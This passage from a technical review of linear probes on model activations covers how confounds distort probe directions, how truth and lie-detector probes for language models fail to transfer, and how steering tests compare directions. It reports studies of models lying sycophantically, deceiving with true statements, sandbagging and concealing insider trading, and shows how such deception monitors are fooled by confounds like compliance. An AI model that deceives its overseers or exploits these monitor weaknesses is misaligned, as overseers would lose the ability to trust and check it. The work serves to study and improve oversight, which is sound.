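| Fisher's discriminant | 0 | 28°, away from the distractor | 1.86 | 0.42 | 80% |
| Difference of means | 1 | 0° | 3.44 | 0.29 | 74% |
| First principal component | no limit | 46°, towards the distractor | 5.42 | 0.09 | 62% |

The most accurate probe direction can therefore be one along which the activations hardly move. This matters when trying to stop a concept from affecting a classifier. Changing the concept moves the activations along the pattern, so a linear classifier's score stays the same only if its weights are perpendicular to the pattern. In the example, a classifier's weights of (1.92, 3.56) are perpendicular to the filter, but its score still changes by 1.92 for each unit change in the concept.

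Fel and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which the background correlates with the kind of bird. They trained classifiers on the fixed activations of an image model and penalised them for depending on a background direction, which they chose using different values of γ. With Fisher's discriminant, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was only about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. This accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, stayed roughly level between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and fell again as the direction approached the first principal component.

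The experiment is a strong reason not to use the discriminant for this purpose, but it does not show that the difference of means is the best alternative, since the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 percentage points better near γ = 1.5. Fel and colleagues use the difference of means because it has a simple formula. Its advantage also does not appear in every experiment. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet18 with a similar penalty and tested it on images that all contained the unwanted artefact. For timestamps, accuracy was 73% with the pattern and between 54% and 60% with four kinds of filter. For brightened X-rays, it was 67% with the pattern but 74% with logistic regression weights. They suggest that other useful signals were correlated with the direction of the artefact.

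### How often irrelevant features receive large weights

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that weights are often less misleading than the examples of Haufe and colleagues suggest, because those examples have unusually weak signals. They took recordings from electrodes in the brain of a resting patient and added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels in about half of the trials, varying the signal's strength and the number of channels that contained it. They then trained a support vector machine, and a second classifier that favours using few channels, to recognise the trials with the added signal.

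Channels without the signal seldom ranked among the ten with the largest weights. When they did, the signal was usually weak, and this did not happen with strong signals. Testing each channel separately, which many researchers consider safer, also produced false positives, mostly when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that researchers can sometimes trust the weights to indicate where the signal is, but that it is hard to know whether a particular data set is one of those cases.

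The geometry of the maximum-margin plane may explain why strong signals helped. In the example with two line segments, doubling the distance between the classes while T stays at 0.6 reduces the tilt from 37 to 16 degrees, and multiplying the distance by five reduces it to 6 degrees. When the classes are far apart compared with the distractor's range, tilting the plane adds little to the margin. This explanation does not apply to the overlapping Gaussian classes, where making Δ longer lengthens B⁻¹Δ without changing its direction.

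The reply also concerns which channels matter, an easier question than which way a vector points. Across all the simulations, the cosine between the support vector machine's weights and the added signal averaged 0.66, an angle of 49 degrees. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda raised it to 0.84 by averaging the absolute values of the weights over time within each channel, but taking absolute values hides any wrong signs. They also did not vary how the noise was correlated between channels, and those correlations turn the filter away from the signal.

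The angles of 73 and 77 degrees suggest that the favourable case is not the usual one for language models, at least for the labels that Mehrafarin and Konstas studied. The weights remain the better choice for detecting a concept. Pahde and colleagues recommend filters for systems that only need to detect whether a concept is present, because removing the distractor's influence makes detection accurate.

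### Where the pattern fails

The pattern describes the concept's effect well only if the concept moves the activations by about the same vector in every text. Suppose it adds (0, 1) in half of the texts and (0, −1) in the other half. The difference of means is then zero, although the concept moves every activation by one unit. If the vector varies less, the average direction may still fit no single text well. When the activations depend nonlinearly on the concept, Haufe and colleagues suggest fitting a nonlinear model of that dependence, but this usually gives no simple formula and no single direction.

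Small samples also turn the direction away from the concept. Even if the distractor is independent of the label, its average will differ slightly between the classes by chance. With 50 texts per class and a variance of 4, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.4. A difference of that size changes Δ from (2, 0) to (2.24, 0.32), which turns it 8 degrees towards the distractor. A stronger distractor takes more texts to average out.

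A real association between the distractor and the label has the same effect, and more data does not remove it. If the average of t is 0.5 in the positive class and −0.5 in the negative class, its correlation with the label is only about 0.24, but Δ becomes (2.6, 0.8), 17 degrees from the concept. Haufe and colleagues warn that a strong artefact can dominate the pattern even if it is only weakly correlated with the label.

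In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) show the effect in image networks. They computed a pattern vector for each of 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, such as "beard", "necktie" and "smiling". The cosine similarity between two attributes' vectors closely tracked how often the attributes occurred together. Adding the "necktie" vector to the internal code of an image generator could therefore also add a moustache.

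Erogullari and colleagues reduce the overlap by adjusting all the vectors together and penalizing any that are not perpendicular. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost perpendicular and their AUROC had fallen only slightly. The adjusted vectors are easier to use separately, but they may not be the network's own directions, because the network may represent two concepts along directions that overlap. The photographs alone are not enough to determine how much of the similarity between the "beard" and "necktie" vectors comes from the network and how much comes from both appearing mostly on men.

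## Confounds in the labels and transfer to new data

In the celebrity photographs, a probe for neckties could partly respond to beards and other male features. Being male is a confound because it is correlated with the label in the training data but is not the concept of interest. A confound's average differs between the classes however many examples there are, unlike a distractor's.

### When the concept and the confound always agree

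Let c be 1 when an example has the concept and −1 when it doesn't, and let f record the confound in the same way. If the concept moves activations along a vector a and the confound moves them along g, an activation is

x = ca + fg + e

where e is everything else, which we assume is unrelated to the label. If f equals c in every training example, this becomes

x = c(a + g) + e

The vectors a and g now appear only as a sum. The activations would be the same if the network represented only the concept, or only the confound, along a + g. We therefore cannot tell from the training data whether a probe responds to the concept or the confound. The difference of means is 2(a + g), and Fisher's discriminant is B⁻¹ times this vector, so neither can separate a from g.

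The problem appears only on data where the confound no longer tracks the concept. Suppose a = (1, 0), g = (0, 2) and e scatters equally in all directions, so that we can take w = (1, 2). The concept then adds c to the score and the confound adds 4f. If f = −c for every example in new data, the score is −3c plus noise, and most negative examples score above most positive ones. An AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore a typical sign of a confound. An AUROC of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the concept and the confound may be cancelling out.

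Testing a probe on held-out examples from the same source does not reveal a confound, because the confound correlates with the label there too. Training on random labels doesn't reveal it either, since shuffling breaks the label's link with both the confound and the intended property.

A few training examples that break the correlation between concept and confound can help, but how much depends on the fitting method. Suppose the concept direction is a = (1, 0) and the confound direction is g = (0, 1), with 100 positive examples at (1, 1) and 100 negative ones at (−1, −1). The maximum-margin direction and the difference of means both lie 45 degrees from a. Moving one positive example to (1, −1), where it has the concept without the confound, turns the maximum-margin direction to a but turns the difference of means by less than half a degree. If that example is instead at (−1, 1), where it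 has the confound without the concept and is mislabelled as positive, the maximum-margin direction turns to g.

### Truth probes and negated sentences

Truth probes are a well-studied case. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to distinguish true from false statements using a language model's activations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for Meta's 60-layer LLaMA 30b. They trained the probes on statements about several topics, such as animals, cities and companies, and tested them on a topic left out of training. When that topic was scientific facts, the probes were 81–83% accurate.

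On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. Probes that ignored the negation would have been right on these sentences about as often as they were wrong on the originals, which was less than 20% of the time. So the probes responded to the negation, but not enough to get most sentences right. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in ordinary statements.

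They then added the original versions of the test statements to the training data, together with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. This is weaker evidence than the first result, because the negations made up only about 3% of the enlarged training set, and fitting them well would have reduced the total loss only slightly. The probes were nonlinear, so a more flexible classifier does not by itself solve the problem.

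One candidate for the other feature is how probable the text is. Language models learn from text in which "Paris" and "France" often occur together, so they find "The city of Paris is in France" more probable than the same sentence with "Poland". Marks and Tegmark measured this link for LLaMA-2-70B by correlating each statement's truth with the log-probability that the model assigned to it:

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log-probability |
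|---|---|
| "The city of … is in …" | 0.85 |
| The same with "not" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word … means …" | 0.95 |
| The same with "not" | −0.89 |

The correlation reverses because "France" is also the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", where it makes the statement false. Training on statements together with their negations therefore largely cancels the confound. Suppose the log-probability, measured in standard deviations from each data set's average, moves activations along g. With classes of equal size, its average is 0.85 among true city statements and −0.63 among true negated ones. Combining equal numbers of both brings the average among true statements to 0.11, so the difference of means changes from 2(a + 0.85g) to 2(a + 0.11g). For the translations, the average falls from 0.95 to 0.03.

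The same algebra explains how directions from two data sets can look unrelated. If the confound agrees with truth in one set and opposes it in the other, the two sets' differences of means are 2(a + g) and 2(a − g), whose dot product is 4(|a|² − |g|²). These vectors are roughly opposite when g is much longer than a, perpendicular when the lengths are equal, and similar when a is much longer. Marks and Tegmark observed this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions separating true from false for city statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally similar. Even in the perpendicular case, averaging the two differences gives 2a, the component they share.

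Training on statements together with their opposites also improved transfer. Adding negated city statements helped mainly with negated translations, perhaps only because the probe had learned to handle "not". Adding "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y" also raised average accuracy on the other data sets, whose sentences look very different from these comparisons. For LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on both kinds of comparison were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations.

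Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where probable statements are usually true, but worse than chance on data sets where probable statements are usually false. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides text probability.

Training a probe on statements and their opposites cancels out a confound only if its correlation with truth reverses between the two data sets. Being commonly believed correlates with truth in both, since most people believe that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in Poland. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from being commonly believed or being verifiable.

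Irrelevant context can also change a probe's output. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024, *Truth-value judgment in language models*) put a premise before each statement and compared the probe's output with and without it. Relevant premises changed the output, as they should, but unrelated premises and strings of random characters often changed it too. A probe tested only on isolated sentences may therefore behave differently in a conversation.

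### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained to identify correct answers fail to transfer between tasks, and concludes that the geometry of truth depends on the task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have both general and task-specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on one task can learn a mixture of the two.

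They built data sets for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (such as "Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. Two more data sets cover lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model abandoned its own answer for the expert's, they labelled the reply a lie. In the matching honest example, the expert preferred the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so agreement alone does not distinguish lies from honest replies.

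The other set, called expectation-inverted, tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then counts as the lie because it violates what the user expects.

Logistic regression probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others, but scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two lying sets. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Its training labels were the reverse of factual truth, so a score below 0.5 is expected, but a probe that responded only to factual truth would have scored close to 0.

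A shared confound may explain some of the transfer among the kinds of truth. For every kind except ethical truth, Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote true claims and then made them false, sometimes by adding "not", so "not" is probably more common in the false statements of those four sets. Ying and colleagues reduced this problem by also changing quantities and swapping in wrong information. The ethical set uses a different format, with the replies "This is wrong" and "This is not wrong", so "not" is unlikely to explain all of the transfer.

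A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best individual probes. So a general direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly between two domains. But a direction that works on every domain may not represent a concept they share. Suppose truth moves activations along (1, 0) in one domain and along (0, 1) in another. A probe trained on either domain is at chance on the other, yet w = (1, 1) separates both. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of domain-specific ones.

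To find both general and domain-specific directions, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this until they had five perpendicular general directions. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing these directions and others shared by several domains, they trained new probes on one domain at a time. These probes were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere. They may be detecting a narrow form of truth or a confound specific to that data set, and we can't determine which from their accuracy.

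A separate experiment used erasure to remove all linear information about one kind of truth. Probes trained on the other kinds still worked in their own domains, but they transferred to only some other domains. This suggests that different groups of domains share different directions.

The angle between two probes was a poor predictor of how well they transferred. A linear fit on the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains, whereas the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98%. The ordinary cosine weights all directions equally, although most of the variation in the 8,192-dimensional activations lies in fewer than 100 directions.

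The 98% figure is less surprising because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores of two probes, one of which was trained on the test domain. That probe separates the classes almost perfectly, so agreeing with it is almost the same as classifying correctly. The measure helps explain a failure afterwards, but it cannot predict transfer to an unlabeled domain, because computing it requires a probe trained on that domain.

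Sycophantic lying was easier to detect in models before chat training. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on it in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves sycophancy away from other forms of untruth. In two pairs of Qwen models, the directions moved apart only when the probes had a stronger penalty, so part of the effect depends on how the probes were fitted.

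They also tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They added a fixed multiple of each direction to the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama while it judged 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type. The domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general directions lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since they multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93. Using factual questions also favours directions from factual domains. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the relative log-probability of the correct answer more than the general directions did.

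### Deception, role-play and disputed labels

Labeling is an additional problem for deception probes because researchers disagree about which examples are deceptive. A speaker can say something false without trying to mislead anyone, and can mislead with a true statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A probe trained on true and false sentences has the wrong label for these cases.

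Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the opposite case, falsehoods with no intent to deceive. They used two existing probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One came from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and the other from role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Every test reply counted as honest, so any alarm was false:

| Test | Share of replies flagged as deceptive |
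|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", or an actor reciting a lie | 87–100% for both probes |
| An alien's view of Earth, or paraphrasing or translating a lie | Below 36% for both probes |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% for the instruction probe, 96% for the role-play probe |

The recital results show that the probes do not detect an intent to deceive the user, because an actor rehearsing a line has none. It is less clear what they do detect. Translations contain the same lies as recitals, but the probes rarely flag them. The dramatic setting might matter more than the lie itself, but the translations are also in Spanish, and the sample paraphrase includes honest commentary, which lowers the reply's average score. The rate for aliens may be low simply because the sample reply correctly names Russia as the largest country.

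Role-play causes another problem because the instructions often reveal the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three language models. For each question, a model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. Most existing probes separated the true replies from the false ones fairly well, but a probe could do this by recognising the prompt, since every false reply followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt. To remove this clue, the researchers placed both replies after the same character prompt.

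They also built three test sets in which a suspected confound opposes the truth. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the next wrong answer more probable. In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which follows it. The AUROCs for six probes on Llama 3.3 70B were:

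| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, with negations, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
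| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements, negations and forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compliance column shows the reversal from the algebra above. An AUROC of 0.03 means that the probe separates the two kinds of answer almost perfectly but scores the false ones as more truthful. In ordinary training data, a model that answers truthfully is usually also doing what the user asked, so a truth probe can learn to respond to obedience.

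The last row is the probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose. A third of its training questions come with a system prompt instructing the model to answer incorrectly, so giving the true answer means disobeying. If truth and obedience agree in the other two thirds, their correlation is still about 1/3, and the difference of means would keep a third of the confound. Logistic regression can use the questions where they disagree to remove more of it. The perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are weak evidence of a general truth probe, because the training data also set truth against those confounds. The result with the character prompt is more informative, because the training data contained no such characters.

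The definition of a lie affects these scores too. Von Klinski and colleagues count any reply that contradicts the assistant's usual belief as a lie, even if the character believes it. Gupta and colleagues treat a medieval peasant character who states false beliefs as honest. If a probe flags the peasant's claim that people can see evil spirits, the flag is correct under the first definition and a false alarm under the second.

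### Choosing probes and components that transfer

If deception comes in several forms, a separate probe for each may work better than one probe for all. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* with Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They put the same facts after an honest prompt and a dishonest one, and trained a probe to tell which prompt came before each fact. They varied the prompts to target types of deception such as evasion, concealment and forgery. Across ten test sets, the standard prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689, the best single alternative gave 0.721, and choosing the best targeted probe for each set gave 0.797.

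The last figure is too optimistic, because they chose each probe after seeing its results on that set. When they chose the best of 16 probes on half of a test set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a new test set for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8 of the 16, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Matching the probe to the type of deception helps, but many probes also detect types they were not designed for.

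Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. This may be because both classes contain the same facts, so only the prompts distinguish them. That explanation is simpler than Natarajan and colleagues' interpretation that the probes detect intent. Any difference between the prompts can affect w, whether or not it concerns intent.

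One of their own examples fits a compliance confound better. The prompt tells the model to protect Boeing's reputation, even by leaving things out, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer, which goes against the instructions, as deceptive, while a probe trained on prompts about overt lies did not.

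Yoo and Skapars tried to remove confounds from the activations instead of the labels. They trained deception probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on reports that may conceal insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately performing poorly on a test). Before training, they restricted the activations to a few principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training activations vary most. If a confound lies mainly in some components and deception in others, dropping the confound's components keeps the probe from relying on it.

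| Activations used by the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| About 15 components chosen with labels from the test domain | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The bottom row is an upper bound because it uses labels from the new domain, which are normally unavailable. It still shows that the role-play data contained a direction that transfers but that ordinary training missed. For the middle row, a language model compared the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and rated how well the contrast would generalise. Using these ratings closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. Keeping the components to which the original probe gave the most weight did not help, as we would expect if those components carried features specific to role-play.

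Replacing linear probes with larger classifiers has not solved the problem of transfer. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole Gemma-3 language models to classify whether they had lied. The average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new types. Detectors transferred best between similar settings, such as two in which a model pretends to lack a skill.

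Adding more types of lie to the training data did not improve the detectors' results on new types. Joint training did work in the truthfulness study, but there the probe had seen examples from every domain it was tested on. The labels may also have limited the detectors, since a second check with GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels.

### What each training design rules out

The main remedies remove different confounds, so a researcher has to choose them with a particular alternative explanation in mind.

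| Design | What it rules out | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs with the same prompt | The prompt's topic, wording and character | Differences between the replies, such as obedience |
| Statements and their opposites | Properties whose link with the label reverses, such as text probability | Properties that go with truth in both, such as common belief |
| Several domains | Properties that predict the label in only one domain | Properties common to all the domains |
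| A test set that reverses a suspected link | Success that depends mainly on that property | Links that nobody has suspected |

Matched pairs worked as intended in the tests with characters. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored almost the same when the character prompt stopped revealing the label, while the score of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44. But matching did not control for obedience, and the matched-pair probe had the lowest AUROC in the table on that test.

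Opposites and matched pairs can move w towards the concept because they change the training data. A reversed test set does not change w and shows only whether the probe still works when the confound no longer helps. If a researcher then adds such examples to the training data, the test loses much of its value and the researcher needs a new one.

A probe can pass several reversed tests and still fail another. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses answers to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the likelihood, belief and compliance tests, but its AUROC was 0.17 when true and false replies followed the same character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounds to find.

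## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe can classify perfectly even if later layers don't use the information it detects. To test whether they do, researchers steer the model along a direction or erase information from its activations, then measure how the output changes. Both tests can give misleading results, and studies disagree about which fitting method gives the best direction for steering.

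### Information that the model does not use

A model can contain information that does not help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence implies another, using data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the answer. Probes still recovered the property with accuracy well above chance, largely because the word vectors the models started from already contained it.

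Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether a model uses the properties that probes detect in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse its word predictions became. A probe's accuracy for a property did not predict how much removing that property affected the predictions.

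A model can also fail to use information that would improve its answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. On 80 such questions, in every model, a logistic regression probe was at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer the story supports, while the models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.988 when the question offered the two causal directions as options A and B, so whether it used the information depended on the format of the question.

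The probe may overstate how well the models represent causation. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that its labels were partly confounded with the question's format, and a probe fitted to one phrasing scored only 0.67 on average on the others.

Artificial sequences allow a cleaner test, because researchers can calculate what a good predictor should compute. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3-1.7B sequences from hidden Markov models, which emit symbols according to a hidden state that changes at random. They probed the activations for the prediction that uses only the latest symbol. They could read it well both in sequences where the latest symbol nearly reveals the hidden state and in sequences where good prediction requires a long history. Swapping in this prediction from another sequence changed the model's output to match in the first kind,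 but had almost no effect in the second.

### Steering a model's judgement of truth

Marks and Tegmark first looked for where to intervene. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then copied in individual activations from a run where "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Activations at the statement's last word and closing punctuation strongly influenced whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE", so they steered at those positions.

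Each test prompt shows two Spanish translations with the correct labels, followed by a third translation for the model to label. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". It equals D₊ for true statements, D₋ for false ones, and D* for false ones after adding a vector θ to the activations. The normalised effect is

(D* − D₋)/(D₊ − D₋)

An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. If D₋ is −0.6, D₊ is 0.8 and D* is 0.1, the effect is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. The opposite test subtracts θ from true statements and measures how far the model moves towards its usual answer for false ones.

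| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
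| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

On the 13B model, a probe's accuracy on the Spanish translations was a poor guide to its direction's effect. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, but the difference of means had a much larger effect than logistic regression with every training set. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate but cut the effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26. On the 70B model, the two directions had nearly the same effect.

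### How much the step length could explain

The two kinds of probe did not take equally long steps. Marks and Tegmark chose the length of θ so that adding it to the average false activation, μ₋, gives the same probe score as the average true one, μ₊. Write Δ for μ₊ − μ₋ and θ = kw. The condition w·(μ₋ + kw) = w·μ₊ then gives k = w·Δ/|w|², so

θ = (w·Δ/|w|²)w

This step is the projection of Δ onto w, and it is the smallest change that raises the probe's score by the required amount. Its length is |Δ| cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and Δ. When the difference of means is used as the direction, w equals Δ and the step is all of Δ. The logistic regression step is shorter unless w points in the same direction as Δ, and it is half as long when the angle is 60 degrees.

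A shorter step does not always have a smaller effect. Suppose a displacement v changes the log-odds of "TRUE" against "FALSE" by g·v, where the vector g depends on the later layers. If g points along w, the two steps have the same effect, because w·θ = w·Δ. If g points along Δ, the logistic step has cos² φ times the effect of the other. One factor of cos φ comes from its shorter length and the other from its angle to Δ.

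On the 13B model with city statements, the logistic effects were 0.17 and 0.21 times those of the difference of means. If g points along Δ and the measured effect is proportional to the log-odds, an angle of 63 to 66 degrees between the logistic direction and Δ would explain both ratios. Angles of this size are plausible, since Mehrafarin and Konstas measured a median angle of about 73 degrees between weights and their patterns in Llama-3.1-8B. Lengthening the logistic step to match Δ would then raise the ratios to between 0.41 and 0.46, closing only part of the gap.

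The measure also exaggerates the gap, because probabilities change little when the model is confident. Suppose the log-odds are −3 for false statements and 3 for true ones, and the model puts all its probability on the two labels. An effect of 0.13 then corresponds to 23% of the full change in log-odds, and an effect of 0.77 to 68%. The logistic step would be a third as strong as the other in log-odds, compared with a sixth on the original measure.

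Step length therefore seriously confounds a comparison of how well the two directions work per unit of distance. It matters less for the conclusion that the 13B model does not read truth along w, because if it did, both steps should have worked equally well. This argument assumes that the model's response is roughly linear, which can fail for large steps. In the 70B model, the logistic step was slightly more effective at making the model treat true statements as false (0.99 against 0.89), even though it cannot have been the longer step.

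### Studies that agree and studies that do not

Three later comparisons also favour the difference of means. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested it on models they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, used questions about seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth seeking. *AXBENCH*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests whether steering makes a model work each of 500 concepts into its writing. In contrast, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) found in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that the difference of means had the weakest effect of four directions.

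| Study | Models | Rule for the size of the step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | 96 fine-tuned models | Reflection across the probe's plane | Difference of means affected answers more than logistic regression or Fisher's discriminant |
| Im and Li | Llama-7B-Chat | Best of six multipliers on validation data | Average accuracy of 75% for the difference of means, 57% for a classifier's weights |
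| Wu and colleagues | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | Best of 14 factors for each concept | 0.239 out of 2 for the difference of means, 0.098 for a linear probe |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | 16 models from four families | Several doses, with the strongest in the main comparison | 0.155 for the difference of means, 0.439 for the best probe |

The result of Mallen and colleagues has the same problem with length as that of Marks and Tegmark. They replaced each activation h with its mirror image,

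h' = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w

where w has length one and μ is the average activation. With classes of equal size, this moves each class average by a distance of |w·Δ|, which is again |Δ| cos φ. Reflection along a direction with little variation hardly changes the activations, so a probe that has turned away from a distractor is at a disadvantage here too.

Im and Li allowed longer steps. They scaled the classifier's vector to one standard deviation of the activations along it, then tried multipliers from 0.5 to 3. If that standard deviation covers both classes and the classes are equally large, their averages are at most two standard deviations apart along w, so a multiplier of 2 is enough to cross that gap. Matching the full length of Δ could take a multiplier of up to 4 if w and Δ are 60 degrees apart, which is outside the range they tried.

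They also prove that the difference of means is the optimal steering vector, in the sense that it minimises the average squared distance between a shifted negative activation and its positive partner. The proof uses only the fact that an average minimises squared distance. The result concerns where the activations end up, so it does not guarantee that this vector has the best effect on the model's output.

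Vector length is less likely to explain the result of Wu and colleagues, who gave all the vectors unit length and chose the best steering factor separately for each method and concept. Some imbalance may remain, because they multiplied this factor by the largest score along the direction, and scores along a probe's weights may vary less. The difference of means and the probe detected concepts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. But the difference of means did more than twice as well on the steering score, which combines how well the text includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

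Wu and colleagues also trained a single vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. It scored 0.543 for steering, compared with 0.239 for the difference of means and 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt. It detected concepts about as well as the difference of means, with an AUROC of 0.938.

Several choices by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad could explain why their ranking differed. They moved the activation just before the word that decides whether a statement is true, for example after "The city of Riga is located in". They measured whether the log-probability of the correct ending changed more than that of a random ending of the same length. They computed the difference of means from the last token of complete statements, but intervened where the sentence was not yet true or false. The best probe was trained on every token and learned which ones carry a truth value.

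The position of the intervention cannot be the whole explanation, because another probe that also learned from last tokens had an effect of 0.411. That probe separates truth from whether the statement contains "not". About half of the true and false statements were negations, so negation may have turned the difference of means away from truth. The study's measure also takes the absolute value of the effect, so a direction that changes the probabilities the wrong way still counts as having an effect. Because none of the four directions came from plain logistic regression, the result does not contradict the other comparisons of logistic regression with the difference of means.

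*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) shows that Fisher's discriminant stays close to the difference of means when the scatter of the activations within classes is only moderately uneven. If r is the ratio of the largest within-class variance to the smallest, the cosine between the two directions is at least 2√r/(1 + r), which is 0.80 for r = 4 but only 0.20 for r = 100. A strong penalty or a short training run also keeps a logistic probe near the difference of means. Two studies of logistic regression can therefore disagree because one of them tested a vector that was almost the difference of means.

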